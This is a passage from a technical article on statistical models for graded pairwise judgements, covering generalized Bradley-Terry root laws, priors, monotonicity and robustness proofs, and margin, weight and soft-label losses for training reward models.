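The GBT paper has a "Poisson" entry that mixes up several distributions. The root law in its table is a Poisson count with a random sign, for which the correct function is

Φ(d) = λ(cosh d − 1) + ln cosh(λ sinh d).

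The table instead gives λ cosh d. Apart from a constant, this is the Skellam function with μ = λ/2, which users would probably want for goal differences.

Real scores often don't fit the Skellam distribution. Football has more draws than the distribution predicts, and Szczecinski notes that one remedy, mixing in extra draws at every gap, can make the fitting problem non-convex. A volleyball match can't end level or be won by more than three sets, so *Bayesian models for prediction of the set-difference in volleyball* (2019) removes these outcomes from the distribution. In the GBT family, an analyst can easily handle both problems by raising f(0) to add draws or setting f to zero for impossible outcomes, and the result is still a root law with a convex loss.

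The gain from using goal differences can be small. In *FIFA ranking* (2022), a Skellam model of international matches had a log-score of 0.845 (lower is better), compared with 0.857 for a method that gave more weight to wins by larger margins. The paper calls it "at least debatable" whether this improvement would justify changing the official ranking.

### Choosing a root law from data

The overall distribution of grades in a dataset is not the root law, because it also reflects real differences between the options. When many pairs contain one good and one bad response, strong grades will be common even if judges rarely give them to equally good responses.

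One solution is to estimate the root law and the scores together by maximum likelihood, as with learned cut points. For sports, Szczecinski also proposes a shortcut that uses home advantage. If playing at home adds the same amount η to every gap and the teams are otherwise similar, a home win of size r is exp(2rη) times as common as an away win of the same size.

Suppose 20% of matches are strong home wins, 25% weak home wins, 25% draws, 20% weak away wins and 10% strong away wins. Strong home wins are twice as common as strong away wins, so setting r = 1 for a strong win gives exp(2η) = 2. Weak home wins are 1.25 times as common as weak away wins, so a weak win has r = ln 1.25 / ln 2, about 0.32. Removing the home advantage gives a root law of 26% draws, 23% weak wins each way and 14% strong wins each way.

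This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. It fails if there is no home advantage, and it treats any real spread in the teams' strengths as part of the root law. For chatbot responses, the nearest equivalent to home advantage is the order in which judges see them. In HelpSteer2, judges graded the second response "slightly better" 1.25 times as often as the first, but gave it a stronger grade only 1.06 times as often. By the same calculation, "slightly better" would be worth more than three times as much as a stronger grade, so the order of responses evidently does not act like a constant addition to the gap.

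Repeated judgements are more reliable. A developer could have many people grade the same pairs, find the pairs whose average outcome is close to zero, and use the distribution of grades on those pairs. The panel needs to be large, because with three judges an unequal pair can easily average zero by chance.

For sliders, Fageot and colleagues offer the convenient beta laws, in which f(r) is proportional to (1 − r²)^(β−1). Values of β near zero put almost all answers at the two ends, β = 1 gives the uniform law, and larger values concentrate answers around the middle. The variance is 1/(2β + 1), so an observed variance of 0.2 among equal pairs suggests β = 2. The predicted outcome for a gap of 1 is then 0.19. The paper's formulas for β = 1 and β = 2 are correct, but its general series is wrong because it doesn't reduce to the uniform case at β = 1.

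For any root law, the variance of the outcomes must equal the slope of the expected outcome at every gap, and this can be tested against data. Under the uniform law, the variance falls from 0.33 for equal options to 0.10 at a gap of 3. If judges disagree as much about obviously unequal pairs as about equal ones, the uniform law is wrong.

Analysts can also compare models by how well they predict comparisons left out of the fit. They must then restore the term −ln f(r), which the training loss omits, because its size differs between root laws. Han and colleagues compared two models for the four possible results, 2:0, 2:1, 1:2 and 0:2, in nearly 26,000 best-of-three tennis matches. One was an ordered logit. The other, called the "general BT model", assumed that each set independently follows Bradley-Terry, and despite its name it is outside the GBT family. The average prediction loss was 1.237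 for the ordered logit and 1.321 for the general BT model, compared with 1.386 for random guessing. In simulations, the model that had generated the data had the lower loss. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison between GBT and threshold models on graded chatbot responses.

### What a wrong root law does

A root law with the right shape but the wrong width mostly changes the unit of the scores. With a Gaussian root law, only the unit changes, and doubling the variance v halves every fitted score difference.

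Assuming the wrong shape for the outcome distribution distorts some gaps more than others. Suppose the outcomes follow the uniform law but are fitted with a Gaussian model of the same variance, 1/3. With unlimited judgements of each pair, true gaps of 1, 3 and 5 are estimated as 0.94, 2.01 and 2.40. Each pair still has the right winner, but the ranking can change when some options are compared only through others. Suppose A is compared with B, C with D, and D with B, and the first option in each pair truly leads by 3.2, 1.5 and 1.5 respectively. A is then truly ahead of C by 0.2. Under the Gaussian model, A's estimated lead over B is 2.07 and C's is 2.63, so C ranks first.

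Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, tested this mismatch in a simulation with 100 options, generating outcomes from uniform root laws and fitting them with Gaussian ones. The correlation between true and estimated scores was almost the same as with the correct root laws, and it approached 1 as the data grew. However, correlation does not depend on the unit of the scores. The test was also mild, because the true scores had a standard deviation of 1, so only about 3% of gaps exceeded 3, where the two models differ most. Comparisons used to train reward models may include many larger gaps, for instance between a correct answer and gibberish.

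Using a single root law for all pairs is a stronger assumption than giving that law any particular shape. Two nearly identical responses and a pair of poems that divides readers can both have a gap of zero, but judges will put the slider near the middle for the responses and near one end or the other for the poems. Root laws can also differ between annotators. An average answer of 0.3 implies a gap of 4.8 for a cautious person whose root law is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.95 for someone whose root law is uniform over the whole slider.

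The model in *The Benefits of Diversity* can be extended to allow for such differences by giving each comparison its own root law. One fit could then also combine binary choices, slider positions and ratings of single options, treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary option whose score the model learns. The analyst still has to know which root law applies to each comparison. Learning this requires repeated judgements, as does estimating separate cut points.

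## How estimated scores respond to the judgements

A root law determines the loss for each judgement, and the estimated scores minimise the total loss. Without a prior, this loss doesn't always have a minimum, as with the ten judges who all push the slider to the end. Adding a prior solves this problem and also makes it possible to prove how the scores change when one judgement changes.

### Adding a prior

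Fageot and colleagues assume that, before any judgement, each score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The most probable scores after the judgements then minimize

loss = sum over options of s(a)² / (2τ²) + sum over judgements of [Φ(d) − r d].

Each judgement enters the second sum once. The GBT paper's printed formula sums over ordered pairs and so counts every judgement twice, while the gradient in its proofs counts it once. Implementing the printed formula therefore makes the prior half as strong as intended.

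Every term Φ(d) − r d is convex, and the squared scores add a curvature of 1/τ² in every direction, so the total has exactly one minimum. The prior also removes the freedom to add the same number to every score, so the estimated scores always average zero. An option that nobody has judged gets a score of 0.

### One judgement between two options

Suppose A and B have been compared once, the root law is uniform and τ² = 1. The scores average zero, so they are t and −t, and the loss is

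t² + Φ(2t) − 2rt.

Setting its derivative to zero gives t + Φ′(2t) = r, where Φ′(d) = coth d − 1/d. The table shows the resulting gap, 2t, and the gap after ten identical judgements.

| Outcome r | One judgement | Ten judgements | No prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.45 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 4.47 | infinite |

One judgement moves the gap between two estimated scores less than halfway to the value it would have without a prior. Ten judgements move it most of the way for moderate outcomes. For the extreme outcome, the gap keeps growing with more judgements but stays finite.

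### Why a better outcome can't lower a score

Fageot and colleagues prove that GBT scores with a Gaussian prior are monotone for every root law. If A's outcomes improve in one or more existing comparisons and everything else stays the same, A's estimated score rises.

To see why, raise r(A, B) slightly and let h(c) be the rate at which option c's score changes. At the lowest point of the loss, the slope with respect to every score is zero, and it must still be zero after the change. This requires

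h(c)/τ² + sum over options e compared with c of w(c, e) [h(c) − h(e)] = 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for every other option.

Each weight w(c, e) is Φ″ at the score gap between c and e, multiplied by the number of times judges compared them, so it is positive. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* interprets such equations as describing heat flow. In this analogy, the options are rooms, the comparisons are openings between them, and the improved judgement is a pump that moves heat from B's room to A's. Every room also slowly leaks heat outside at a rate set by the prior.

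Adding up all the equations shows that the score changes h(c) sum to zero. They are not all zero, so at least one score must rise. The alternative whose score rises most has a positive h, at least as large as that of any alternative it was compared with, so the left side of its equation is positive. Only A's equation has a positive right side, so this alternative must be A. A larger change in the outcome can be split into small ones, each of which raises A's score.

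By the same argument, A's score also rises relative to every other option's, so A can't fall in the ranking when one of its outcomes improves. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves this stronger property for GBT models.

The GBT paper leaves open which other models are monotone. The heat argument applies to any loss that is convex in the gap and whose slope falls as the outcome improves. The ordered logit with fixed cut points meets both conditions, so it is monotone too. The argument doesn't cover learned cut points, because they can move when a grade changes.

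Monotonicity applies only to improving an existing outcome, so an additional win can still lower a score. As in a training step, a new judgement raises A's score only if its outcome exceeds the expected one. If A leads B by 3 under the uniform law, the expected outcome is 0.67, and a new judgement of 0.5 in A's favour lowers A's score. Only a win by the maximum margin is certain to raise the score. On Tournesol, a video benefits from winning its existing comparisons by more, but not necessarily from a new, modest win over a much weaker video.

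### How far one judgement can move the scores

People often misclick on websites, so one wrong judgement shouldn't change the scores too much. Fageot and colleagues prove a limit for outcomes between −R and R. Adding, removing or changing one judgement moves the whole list of scores by at most

4√2 R τ²,

where the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. They call this property Lipschitz resilience.

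The limit exists because one judgement affects the slope of the loss for only two options, by at most 2R each, and the prior's curvature of 1/τ² determines how far the lowest point can shift in response. The constant is not tight, because a sharper version of the inequality that links slope to distance, which *The Benefits of Diversity* uses, would halve it.

In the two-option example, changing the judgement from −1 to 1 moves A's score from −0.62 to 0.62 and B's from 0.62 to −0.62. Together the scores move a distance of 1.76, well within the theorem's limit of 5.66. The limit becomes very large when the prior is very weak, and there is no limit without a prior. The theorem also gives little protection against a coordinated group, because the limit for a thousand false judgements is a thousand times as high as for one.

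Scores in the Gaussian model are proportional to the outcomes, so a single large enough outcome can move them any distance, as it can an average. With a root law of variance 1, Φ′(d) = d, so the two-option equation becomes t + 2t = r, and the gap between the two scores, 2t, is 2r/3. An outcome of 1 therefore gives a gap of 0.67. If a typing error turns the 1 into 100, the gap becomes 67.

Goal differences are also unbounded, so the theorem fails for them too, but the practical effect is far smaller. In the Skellam model with μ = 1.3, a goal difference of 1 gives a gap of 0.32 and one of 100 gives only 4.3, because the expected difference grows exponentially with the gap.

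### Simulations with 500 options

Fageot and colleagues tested the estimates on 500 options with true scores drawn from a normal distribution of variance 1. They generated slider answers from the uniform GBT model and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They measured error as the squared distance between the estimated and true scores, divided by the squared size of the true scores.

The error fell sharply as the share of compared pairs grew. The other two experiments used 20% of all pairs, about 25,000, so each option appeared in about 100 judgements. In one, the researchers fitted the data with models that assume K equally likely levels. As K increased, the error fell towards that of the continuous model. Tournesol chose 21 levels as a compromise between precision and simplicity for users.

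Some of the improvement as K increases may only be a change of unit. If an analyst keeps only the direction of each slider answer, the binary GBT model estimates every gap between scores at half its true size, because its scores are half of Bradley-Terry's. The resulting error is 0.25, even if the ranking is perfect.

In the last experiment, which varied the prior, a weak prior gave slightly lower error than no prior. This suggests that it does not reduce accuracy with this many judgements. Fageot and colleagues ask whether the best prior variance is the variance of the true scores, but do not answer the question.

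All the data were generated from the model being tested, as acknowledged in the paper. The experiments therefore show that the method recovers scores when its assumptions are true, but they do not test whether people use sliders as the model assumes.

### When options share features

So far each option has had its own score parameter, which doesn't work for a chatbot that must respond to new prompts. A reward model computes scores from features that many responses share. One judgement then changes the scores of responses that nobody compared, and monotonicity can fail.

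*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity* gives a small example in which a linear model scores each response by its number of apologies and its number of worked examples, with a learned weight for each. Response A has one apology, B has two, and C has one worked example and no apologies. Both weights start at 0 and have a prior variance of 1. A judge says that A is much better than B (r = 1). If β is the weight on apologies, then d = β − 2β = −β, and with the uniform root law the best fit is β = −0.76.

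| Response | Apologies | Worked examples | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.76 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A won its only comparison, and its score fell. It now ranks below C, which nobody judged.

The paper calls this behaviour a "bug", and warns that people who notice it may stop reporting their preferences honestly. But the model's inference could be right. If the judge dislikes apologies, a response with one apology is probably worse than a response with none. The fall is a mistake if the judge preferred A for a reason the features leave out, such as its accuracy. A model with only these two features makes the same inference in both cases.

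### The same failure in language models

The gap between A and B did move in the right direction in that example. Bareilles and colleagues show that this is true very generally, including for neural networks. Let g be the gradient of the gap, meaning the list of how much the gap changes with each of the model's parameters. Adding a judgement with a small weight ε and the maximum outcome R changes the gap by approximately

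ε × [R − Φ′(d)] × gᵀ H⁻¹ g,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a proper minimum H curves upwards in every direction, so the last factor is positive, and so is R − Φ′(d). The researchers call this local pairwise monotonicity. They prove a similar result for making an existing outcome slightly stronger. For linear models with a convex loss and a suitable penalty, the result also holds for large changes.

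The theorem may not apply to large networks, because their loss can be flat in many directions, and then H has no inverse. A separate result for a single gradient step requires only that g be nonzero, but it covers a step on one comparison, and training normally averages over many.

For the preferred response's own score there is no such guarantee. In one gradient step, the score of y⁺ rises if

∇s(y⁺) · ∇s(y⁺) > ∇s(y⁺) · ∇s(y⁻),

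and falls if the inequality is reversed. The gradients play the part of the feature lists in the apology example, where the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. A fall is therefore possible when the two responses depend on the model's parameters in similar ways and the rejected one depends on them more strongly.

The individual scores move correctly at the minimum if, in a certain matrix with a row for every possible response to a prompt, the diagonal entry is the largest in each row. Bareilles and colleagues think this condition is highly unlikely to hold for language models, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. The scores could still move correctly without it, so this is a reason to expect violations but does not prove that they occur.

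They also looked for violations directly. They used DPO to train six Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in base and instruction-tuned versions, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback on chatbot responses. In DPO, a response's reward depends on how much more likely the model is to produce it than the reference policy is. They compared the two responses' scores before and after each update. The chosen response's score sometimes fell and the rejected one's sometimes rose. Base models behaved better than instruction-tuned ones, but not consistently.

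A fall in score matters more in a language model than in a list of scores, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1. If the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, the model becomes more likely to give some other response, possibly one that no annotator has seen.

### Features that keep scores monotone

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, looks for models that can score new options and still be monotone. It starts with a linear GBT model, in which a score is a weighted sum of features, and adds what it calls a diffusion prior. For each pair of options known to be similar, the loss includes

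½ × similarity × (difference between their scores)².

If every option keeps its own free score, this penalty alone lets the model generalize. Suppose nobody has judged video C, but its similarity to video A is 1. With τ² = 1, C's estimated score is half of A's. In the heat analogy, the penalty adds more openings between rooms, so the earlier argument still holds and the scores stay monotone.

Shared features need more care. With only two options, the model is monotone if the options have identical features or if

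x(A) · x(B) ≤ the smaller of |x(A)|² and |x(B)|²,

where x(A) is A's list of features. The apology example fails because 2 is greater than 1. Any two lists of equal length, in the geometric sense, meet the condition, so rescaling every list to the same length would repair this case.

Equal lengths aren't enough when there are more options. One of the paper's counterexamples has five options, which could be videos. Videos 1, 2 and 3 share a channel, videos 3, 4 and 5 share a topic, and all five feature lists have the same length. Strengthening a judgement that video 2 is better than video 3 lowers the topic's score, which lowers the scores of videos 4 and 5. Earlier judgements keep video 2's score close to theirs, so the channel's score falls too, and video 2's score falls with it. Video 2's score falls at a rate of 0.05 per unit of improvement in the outcome, and video 3's at 0.53.

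The paper's main theorem gives a sufficient condition for the model to be monotone, for any number of options, any root law and any similarities. The condition concerns the table of dot products x(a) · x(b) between all pairs of options. Whatever positive number is added to each diagonal entry, the inverse of the resulting table must have no positive entries off the diagonal, and each of its rows must have a positive sum. Features that meet this condition are called diffusion embeddings, because they act like further openings between rooms.

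Sorting options into separate groups satisfies the condition. For example, a video's score can be the sum of its channel's score and an adjustment for that video. A new video then starts with its channel's score, and winning a comparison by a larger margin can't lower the winner's score. But the counterexample shows that this guarantee can fail when channels and topics are used together, and real features usually overlap in this way.

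For any given judgement weights and similarities, a developer can also restore monotonicity by giving each option its own score and making the shared features small enough, but the model then learns less about new options. As the shared features shrink to zero, the model becomes the ordinary GBT model, which gives every unjudged option a score of 0.

### How often random features work

The same paper generated random features for 2 to 15 options and checked whether they guaranteed monotone scores. They usually did when features far outnumbered options, and rarely did when options far outnumbered features. Giving each option a score of its own made the guarantee much more likely to hold. A language model has far more possible responses than parameters, which corresponds to the case where the guarantee rarely held, although its features are neither random nor fixed.

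Another experiment measured accuracy with 25 options and 500 comparisons. A model with both individual scores and shared features had a lower error than a model with only one of them. Individual scores were more useful when there were few features, and shared features when there were many. The combined model generated the data, so it had an advantage. The features were also random, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can have both this accuracy and the monotonicity guarantee.

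In a test with 20 options in up to 10 groups, a model that used the grouping needed far fewer comparisons than the ordinary GBT model to reach the same error. The true scores again had the structure that the grouped model assumed.

### Combining comparisons with ratings

In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot and colleagues extend the same theory to ratings of single options. Their model, SCoRa ("Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings"), treats each rating as a comparison with an imaginary option, whose score is the neutral point between good and bad ratings. The loss is still bowl-shaped, so the estimates exist and are unique.

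SCoRa guarantees monotonicity only for score differences. Improving the winner's outcome in a comparison never reduces its lead over the loser, and raising an option's rating never reduces its lead over the neutral point. With shared features, an option's own score can still fall after such a change, as A's did in the apology example. Without shared features, the neutral point is one more room in the heat picture, so the stronger guarantee applies. SCoRa also limits the effect of one judgement when ratings and comparison outcomes are bounded, but the limit grows with the size of the features.

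Whether to collect both ratings and comparisons depends on the purpose. One simulation used 100 options, equal costs and randomly chosen questions. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mix recovered the scores about equally well, with a slight advantage for comparisons.

Fageot and colleagues then looked for a setting where a mix of ratings and comparisons would do better. They assumed that comparisons take more effort than ratings and drew the true scores from a Cauchy distribution, which produces a few extreme values. They gave high-scoring options exponentially more weight in the accuracy measure. The simulated platform collected ratings first and used them to choose pairs of promising options to compare.

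A mix of ratings and comparisons was consistently best in this setting. In the most striking case, the options fell into five groups, all answers were binary and a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating. With the largest budget, the weighted correlation between true and estimated scores rose from about 0.6 with either kind alone to over 0.9 with both. The exact proportions made little difference as long as each kind received at least 10% of the budget. In a further test, collecting ratings first worked better than using comparisons for both stages.

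Ratings compare every option with the same neutral point. If two options are far above it, almost everyone rates both highly, and the ratings barely distinguish them. Under the uniform law, a rating of an option 5 above the neutral point has a Fisher information of 0.04, while a comparison between two equally good options has 0.33. Ratings can find the best candidates with little effort, and comparisons can then put them in order.

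However, the size of the gain depends on an unusual setup. The largest budget would be enough for 1,000 ratings of every option, and the paper says that collecting several independent ratings of an item from one user is unrealistic. The best of 100 Cauchy scores is also typically about 20 points ahead of the second-best, so the exponentially weighted accuracy measure depends almost entirely on one or two options. A platform that has only a few judgements per item and is interested in more than its top item may gain much less.

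## Loss functions that put grades into a reward model

Few developers who collect grades fit a threshold model or a GBT model to them. The most common practice, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to keep only the winner and the loser. Developers who use the grades usually modify the Bradley-Terry loss, −ln σ(d), by subtracting a margin from the gap, multiplying the loss by a weight, or replacing the binary label with a soft one.

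Below, d is the preferred response's reward minus the other response's. The push of a loss is its negative derivative with respect to d, so a training step with a positive push increases d. The plain loss has a push of σ(−d).

### Margins, weights and soft labels

Meta used margins for the reward models in *Llama 2* (2023). It wanted larger reward gaps between responses that differ more, so it subtracted a number m that grows with the grade:

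loss = −ln σ(d − m), with push σ(m − d).

According to Afsharrad and colleagues, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades. The lowest grade, "negligibly better/unsure", has a margin of 0 and therefore counts as an ordinary Bradley-Terry win. Margins can also come from scores for individual responses. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), the margin is the absolute difference between the two responses' scores, so scores of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. The version in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) has a coefficient that scales all the margins. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement from it shrank as Meta scaled up.

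Wang and colleagues introduced the weight in HelpSteer2-Preference. They moved the grade outside the logarithm:

loss = −w ln σ(d), with push w σ(−d),

where w is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as showing the model each "much better" pair three times. A tie would get a weight of 0 and drop out of the data.

With a soft label p, the loss is

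loss = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d), with push p − σ(d).

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values for four grades. When d = 1, the three methods produce these pushes:

| Grade | Plain | Margin (3, 2, 1, 0) | Weight (3, 2, 1) | Soft label (0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much or significantly better | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Better | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
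| Slightly better | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Negligibly better | 0.27 | 0.27 | – | −0.08 |

Margins and weights push the two rewards apart more strongly than the plain loss does, while soft labels weaken that push and can even reverse it. A reward gap of 1 already implies that 73% of judges prefer the first response. The lowest soft label is 65%, so training on it narrows the gap even though the annotator chose the first response.

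The margin and the weight look alike at d = 1, but they act on different pairs. For the top grade, the pushes are:

| Loss | d = −3 | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Margin 3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weight 3 | 2.86 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Soft label 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.22 | −0.003 | −0.05 |

A margin mainly affects the gradient on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. It barely changes the gradient on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, because that gradient is already close to its maximum size of 1. A weight of 3 triples the gradient whatever the difference between the two rewards.

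Wang and colleagues compare the losses in eight cases, with gaps of ±1 and ±3 and grades of 1 and 3. In those cases, wrongly ranked pairs account for 84% of the total gradient under both the plain and weighted losses, but only 66% under the margin loss. Wang and colleagues also argue that the margin loss can undo correct predictions, since it is as high as 2.13 when the gap is 1 and the margin is 3. But training on such a pair widens the gap, which reinforces the correct prediction. It could do harm only indirectly, by using up training effort or by changing parameters that other pairs share.

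Their case for robustness is better. Annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, and the weighted loss gives slight preferences the least influence.

### Where the gap settles

With a soft label p, the gradient of the loss is zero when σ(d) = p, so the target for the reward gap d is ln(p / (1 − p)). This target is about 1.10 (ln 3) for a label of 0.75, and 0.62, 1.73 and 2.94 for labels of 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95. If a pair's gap exceeds its target, training on that pair reduces the gap.

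Margins and weights don't set a target gap for a single pair, because the loss pushes the gap wider whatever its current size. A margin of 3 doesn't stop the gap from growing past 3. In practice, disagreement between judges, parameters shared with other pairs, or the end of training limits the gap.

When judges disagree, each loss is minimized at a finite gap, but the three methods can rank the responses differently. The table shows the fitted gap for three panels of ten judges. The margins and weights are 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", and the corresponding soft labels are 0.75 and 0.95.

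| Loss | All ten: A slightly better | Seven: A much better; three: B much better | Seven: A slightly better; three: B much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | infinite | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Margin | infinite | 3.29 | 1.31 |
| Weight | infinite | 0.85 | −0.25 |
| Soft label | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.16 |

The second panel shows a weakness of weights. If every judge of a pair gives the same grade, the weights cancel and the fitted gap is the same as it would be without them, whether the grade was "slightly better" or "much better". Weights matter only when the fit has to balance the pair's judgements against other judgements or a prior.

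On the third panel, the margin loss gives A a larger lead than the plain loss does, even though three judges think B is much better. Each judgement contributes a gradient of at most 1 with respect to the score difference, so the three judgements for B contribute at most 3 in total, however strong their grades are. The seven judgements for A each have a margin of 1, which is enough to increase A's lead. Under the weighted loss B wins, because three judgements of weight 3 outweigh seven of weight 1. The ordered logit with the cut points used earlier (0.3, 1 and 2) also favours B, by 0.15.

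### Do these losses have a model behind them?

Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three methods use hand-picked numbers and lack a mathematical model of how people assign grades. The second objection is right for weights, but margins and soft labels have more theoretical basis than it suggests.

In the ordered logit, the probability of grade k or higher is σ(d − cₖ). The margin loss is minus the logarithm of this probability with m in place of cₖ, so it is the negative log-likelihood of "at least this grade" when the cut points are fixed. A margin of 3 for "significantly better" therefore means that judges would use that grade half the time when the true gap d is 3, which can be checked against the data.

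For the top grade, "at least this grade" and "this grade" are the same, so the margin loss is the full likelihood. For a lower grade such as "slightly better", the judge also means that A isn't much better, but the margin loss has no term for this. The all-threshold loss contains the same term as the margin loss and adds terms for the cut points above the grade, which penalize large gaps.

The margin loss inflates the rewards because it leaves out the terms for the upper end of each grade's interval. Suppose annotators' true cut points are 1, 2 and 3, with 0 dividing the two directions. With unlimited judgements of each pair, the margin loss would fit a true gap of 1 as about 2.0 and a true gap of 3 as about 5.5. This is close to a change of unit, so it should do little harm to rankings. The missing terms are also why margins have to be set by hand. Without them, lowering a margin always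 lowers the loss, so training would reduce any adjustable margins without limit. Learned cut points avoid this because their loss includes both ends of each interval.

The soft-label loss is the binary GBT loss with a graded outcome put in. If r = p − ½, then

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d) = ln cosh(d/2) − r d + ln 2.

The first two terms on the right are Φ(d) − r d for a judge who can answer only −½ or ½. A grade of ¼ has probability zero under that model, but the fit still makes sense because it matches the expected outcome to the average grade, which requires only the average to be right.

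With evenly spaced labels, the soft-label loss corresponds to a complete probability model of the grades. In this model, an annotator privately polls four people, each of whom independently prefers A with probability σ(d), and reports the share who prefer A as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The negative log-likelihood of that answer is four times the soft-label loss, plus a constant. This is a GBT model in which equally good responses tie 3/8 of the time and receive each of the two extreme grades 1/16 of the time. A developer can check those frequencies against repeated judgements of close pairs. Real annotators probably give extreme grades to pairs that divide opinion more often than the model predicts.

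Weighting the log loss by grade does not correspond to a probability model of the grades. In such a model, the chance of grade w would be c_w σ(d)ʷ, where d is the reward gap and c_w is a positive constant, and the chance of the same grade in the opposite direction would be c_w σ(−d)ʷ. These chances would have to add up to 1 at every d. The sum σ(d)ʷ + σ(−d)ʷ is always 1 for w = 1, but for w = 2 and w = 3 it is larger at wide gaps than at d = 0, so no positive constants can keep the total at 1.

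A weight is better understood as a decision about how much a judgement should count. The fitted gap for a pair is the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight of judgements favouring A to the total weight of those favouring B. Weighting addresses Whitfill and Slocum's complaint that trivial wins count as much as vital ones, but only if "much better" deserves three times the influence of "slightly better".

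### Grades as estimates of a share

Liu and colleagues justify soft labels without describing how judges perceive a gap. Let z be the share of the population that would prefer the first response, and let Z be the label from a randomly chosen annotator, a number between 0 and 1. Their only assumption is that the labels are unbiased:

average of Z = z, for every prompt and pair of responses.

Binary labels satisfy this condition whenever the annotators are a random sample of the population. For grades, Liu and colleagues call the condition the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, although individual guesses could be far off.

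Many patterns of answers can be unbiased. If 80% of people prefer A, annotators who must choose 0 or 1 answer 1 with probability 0.8. Annotators who may also call a tie could answer 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 (a tie) with probability 0.4. The average label is 0.8 in both cases. The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its average depends only on the average label. Every unbiased scale therefore leads to the same reward model, given unlimited data.

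With limited data, the noise in the labels matters. For a share of 0.8, if annotators use only the two labels nearest to it, the variance of one label is:

| Labels available | Answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 (80%), 0 (20%) | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 (20%), 0.75 (80%) | 0.01 |
| Exact share | 0.8 | 0 |

Any unbiased graded label Z can be turned into an unbiased binary label by tossing a coin that lands on A with probability Z, so a binary label is equivalent to a graded one with extra noise. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that grades never increase the Rademacher complexity. This quantity measures how well a class of models can fit random signs, and it appears in the usual bounds on error for new data.

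Their summary, that ordinal feedback is "always better than binary", is slightly too strong. The theorem shows only that the complexity is no higher, and it concerns a bound on the error, not the error itself. The extra grades don't help if annotators use only the two extreme labels. Five grades are also not always better than three. If opinion is evenly divided, annotators with three grades could all call a tie, while annotators with five could split between 0.25 and 0.75, which is unbiased but noisier.

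Liu and colleagues extend the theory to a hinge loss,

Z max(0, C − d) + (1 − Z) max(0, C + d),

which also has the same average for every unbiased scale. But its best gap for a single pair is C for every label above 0.5 and below 1. With their setting of C = 2, labels of 0.6 and 0.95 have the same target, and the grade affects only how strongly training pushes towards it. They found that this loss did worse than the logistic one and suggest coarse tuning of C as one reason. The missing targets could be another.

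### When the labels are biased

Liu and colleagues' proposal to tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response draws on this theory. This wording asks annotators to estimate everyone else's preference, which gives unbiased results only if their errors cancel, whereas annotators who report their own preference need only be a fair sample. Errors in judging text often go in the same direction. If most annotators overestimate how many people like long answers, averaging over more annotators won't remove the bias.

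Even annotators who know the exact share can break the assumption by rounding. If 90% of people prefer A and the nearest labels are 0.75 and 1, every careful annotator will choose 1. The average label is then 1, which makes the target gap infinite instead of ln 9, about 2.2. For the labels to be unbiased, 60% of annotators would have to choose 1 and 40% would have to choose 0.75. The theorem that an unbiased pattern of answers always exists also holds only if the share lies within the range of the labels. If the top label is 0.95, for example, no pattern of answers can average 0.99.

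The bias is largest when guidelines define grades by the size of a difference, as Nvidia's do. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake, so z is close to 1, but annotators who follow the guidelines will call it "slightly better". If that grade is given a label of 0.75, the fitted gap is 1.1. The bias goes the other way for the two medicine doses, since lay opinion might split six to four while an expert correctly answers "much better".

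In both cases the biased label may be more useful. The reward then reflects the average grade, which could be what the developer wanted, but it no longer predicts how many people would choose each response. The main danger is in combining datasets. If one project records only choices and another records sizes, the spelling pair has an unlimited target in the first and a target of 1.1 in the second.

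A developer can test for this by asking one group to choose and another to grade the same pairs, then comparing the average labels. Liu and colleagues' experiments can't test for it because the team generated its graded labels from a reward model's predicted probabilities in a way that makes the labels unbiased.

### Grades in written verdicts

Generative reward models need none of these losses, because they write a judgement as text. Nvidia's versions keep the grades. Wang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer3 by reinforcement learning to predict both the preference and the helpfulness of each response, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the reward for such a model:

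reward = −C₁ × (1 if the format is wrong) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − C₂ × |error in grade|.

The helpfulness scores run from 1 to 5. The grade runs from 1 ("Response 1 is far superior") to 6 (Response 2 is far superior). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model, built in the same framework, that reasons about both responses before writing the scores and the ranking.

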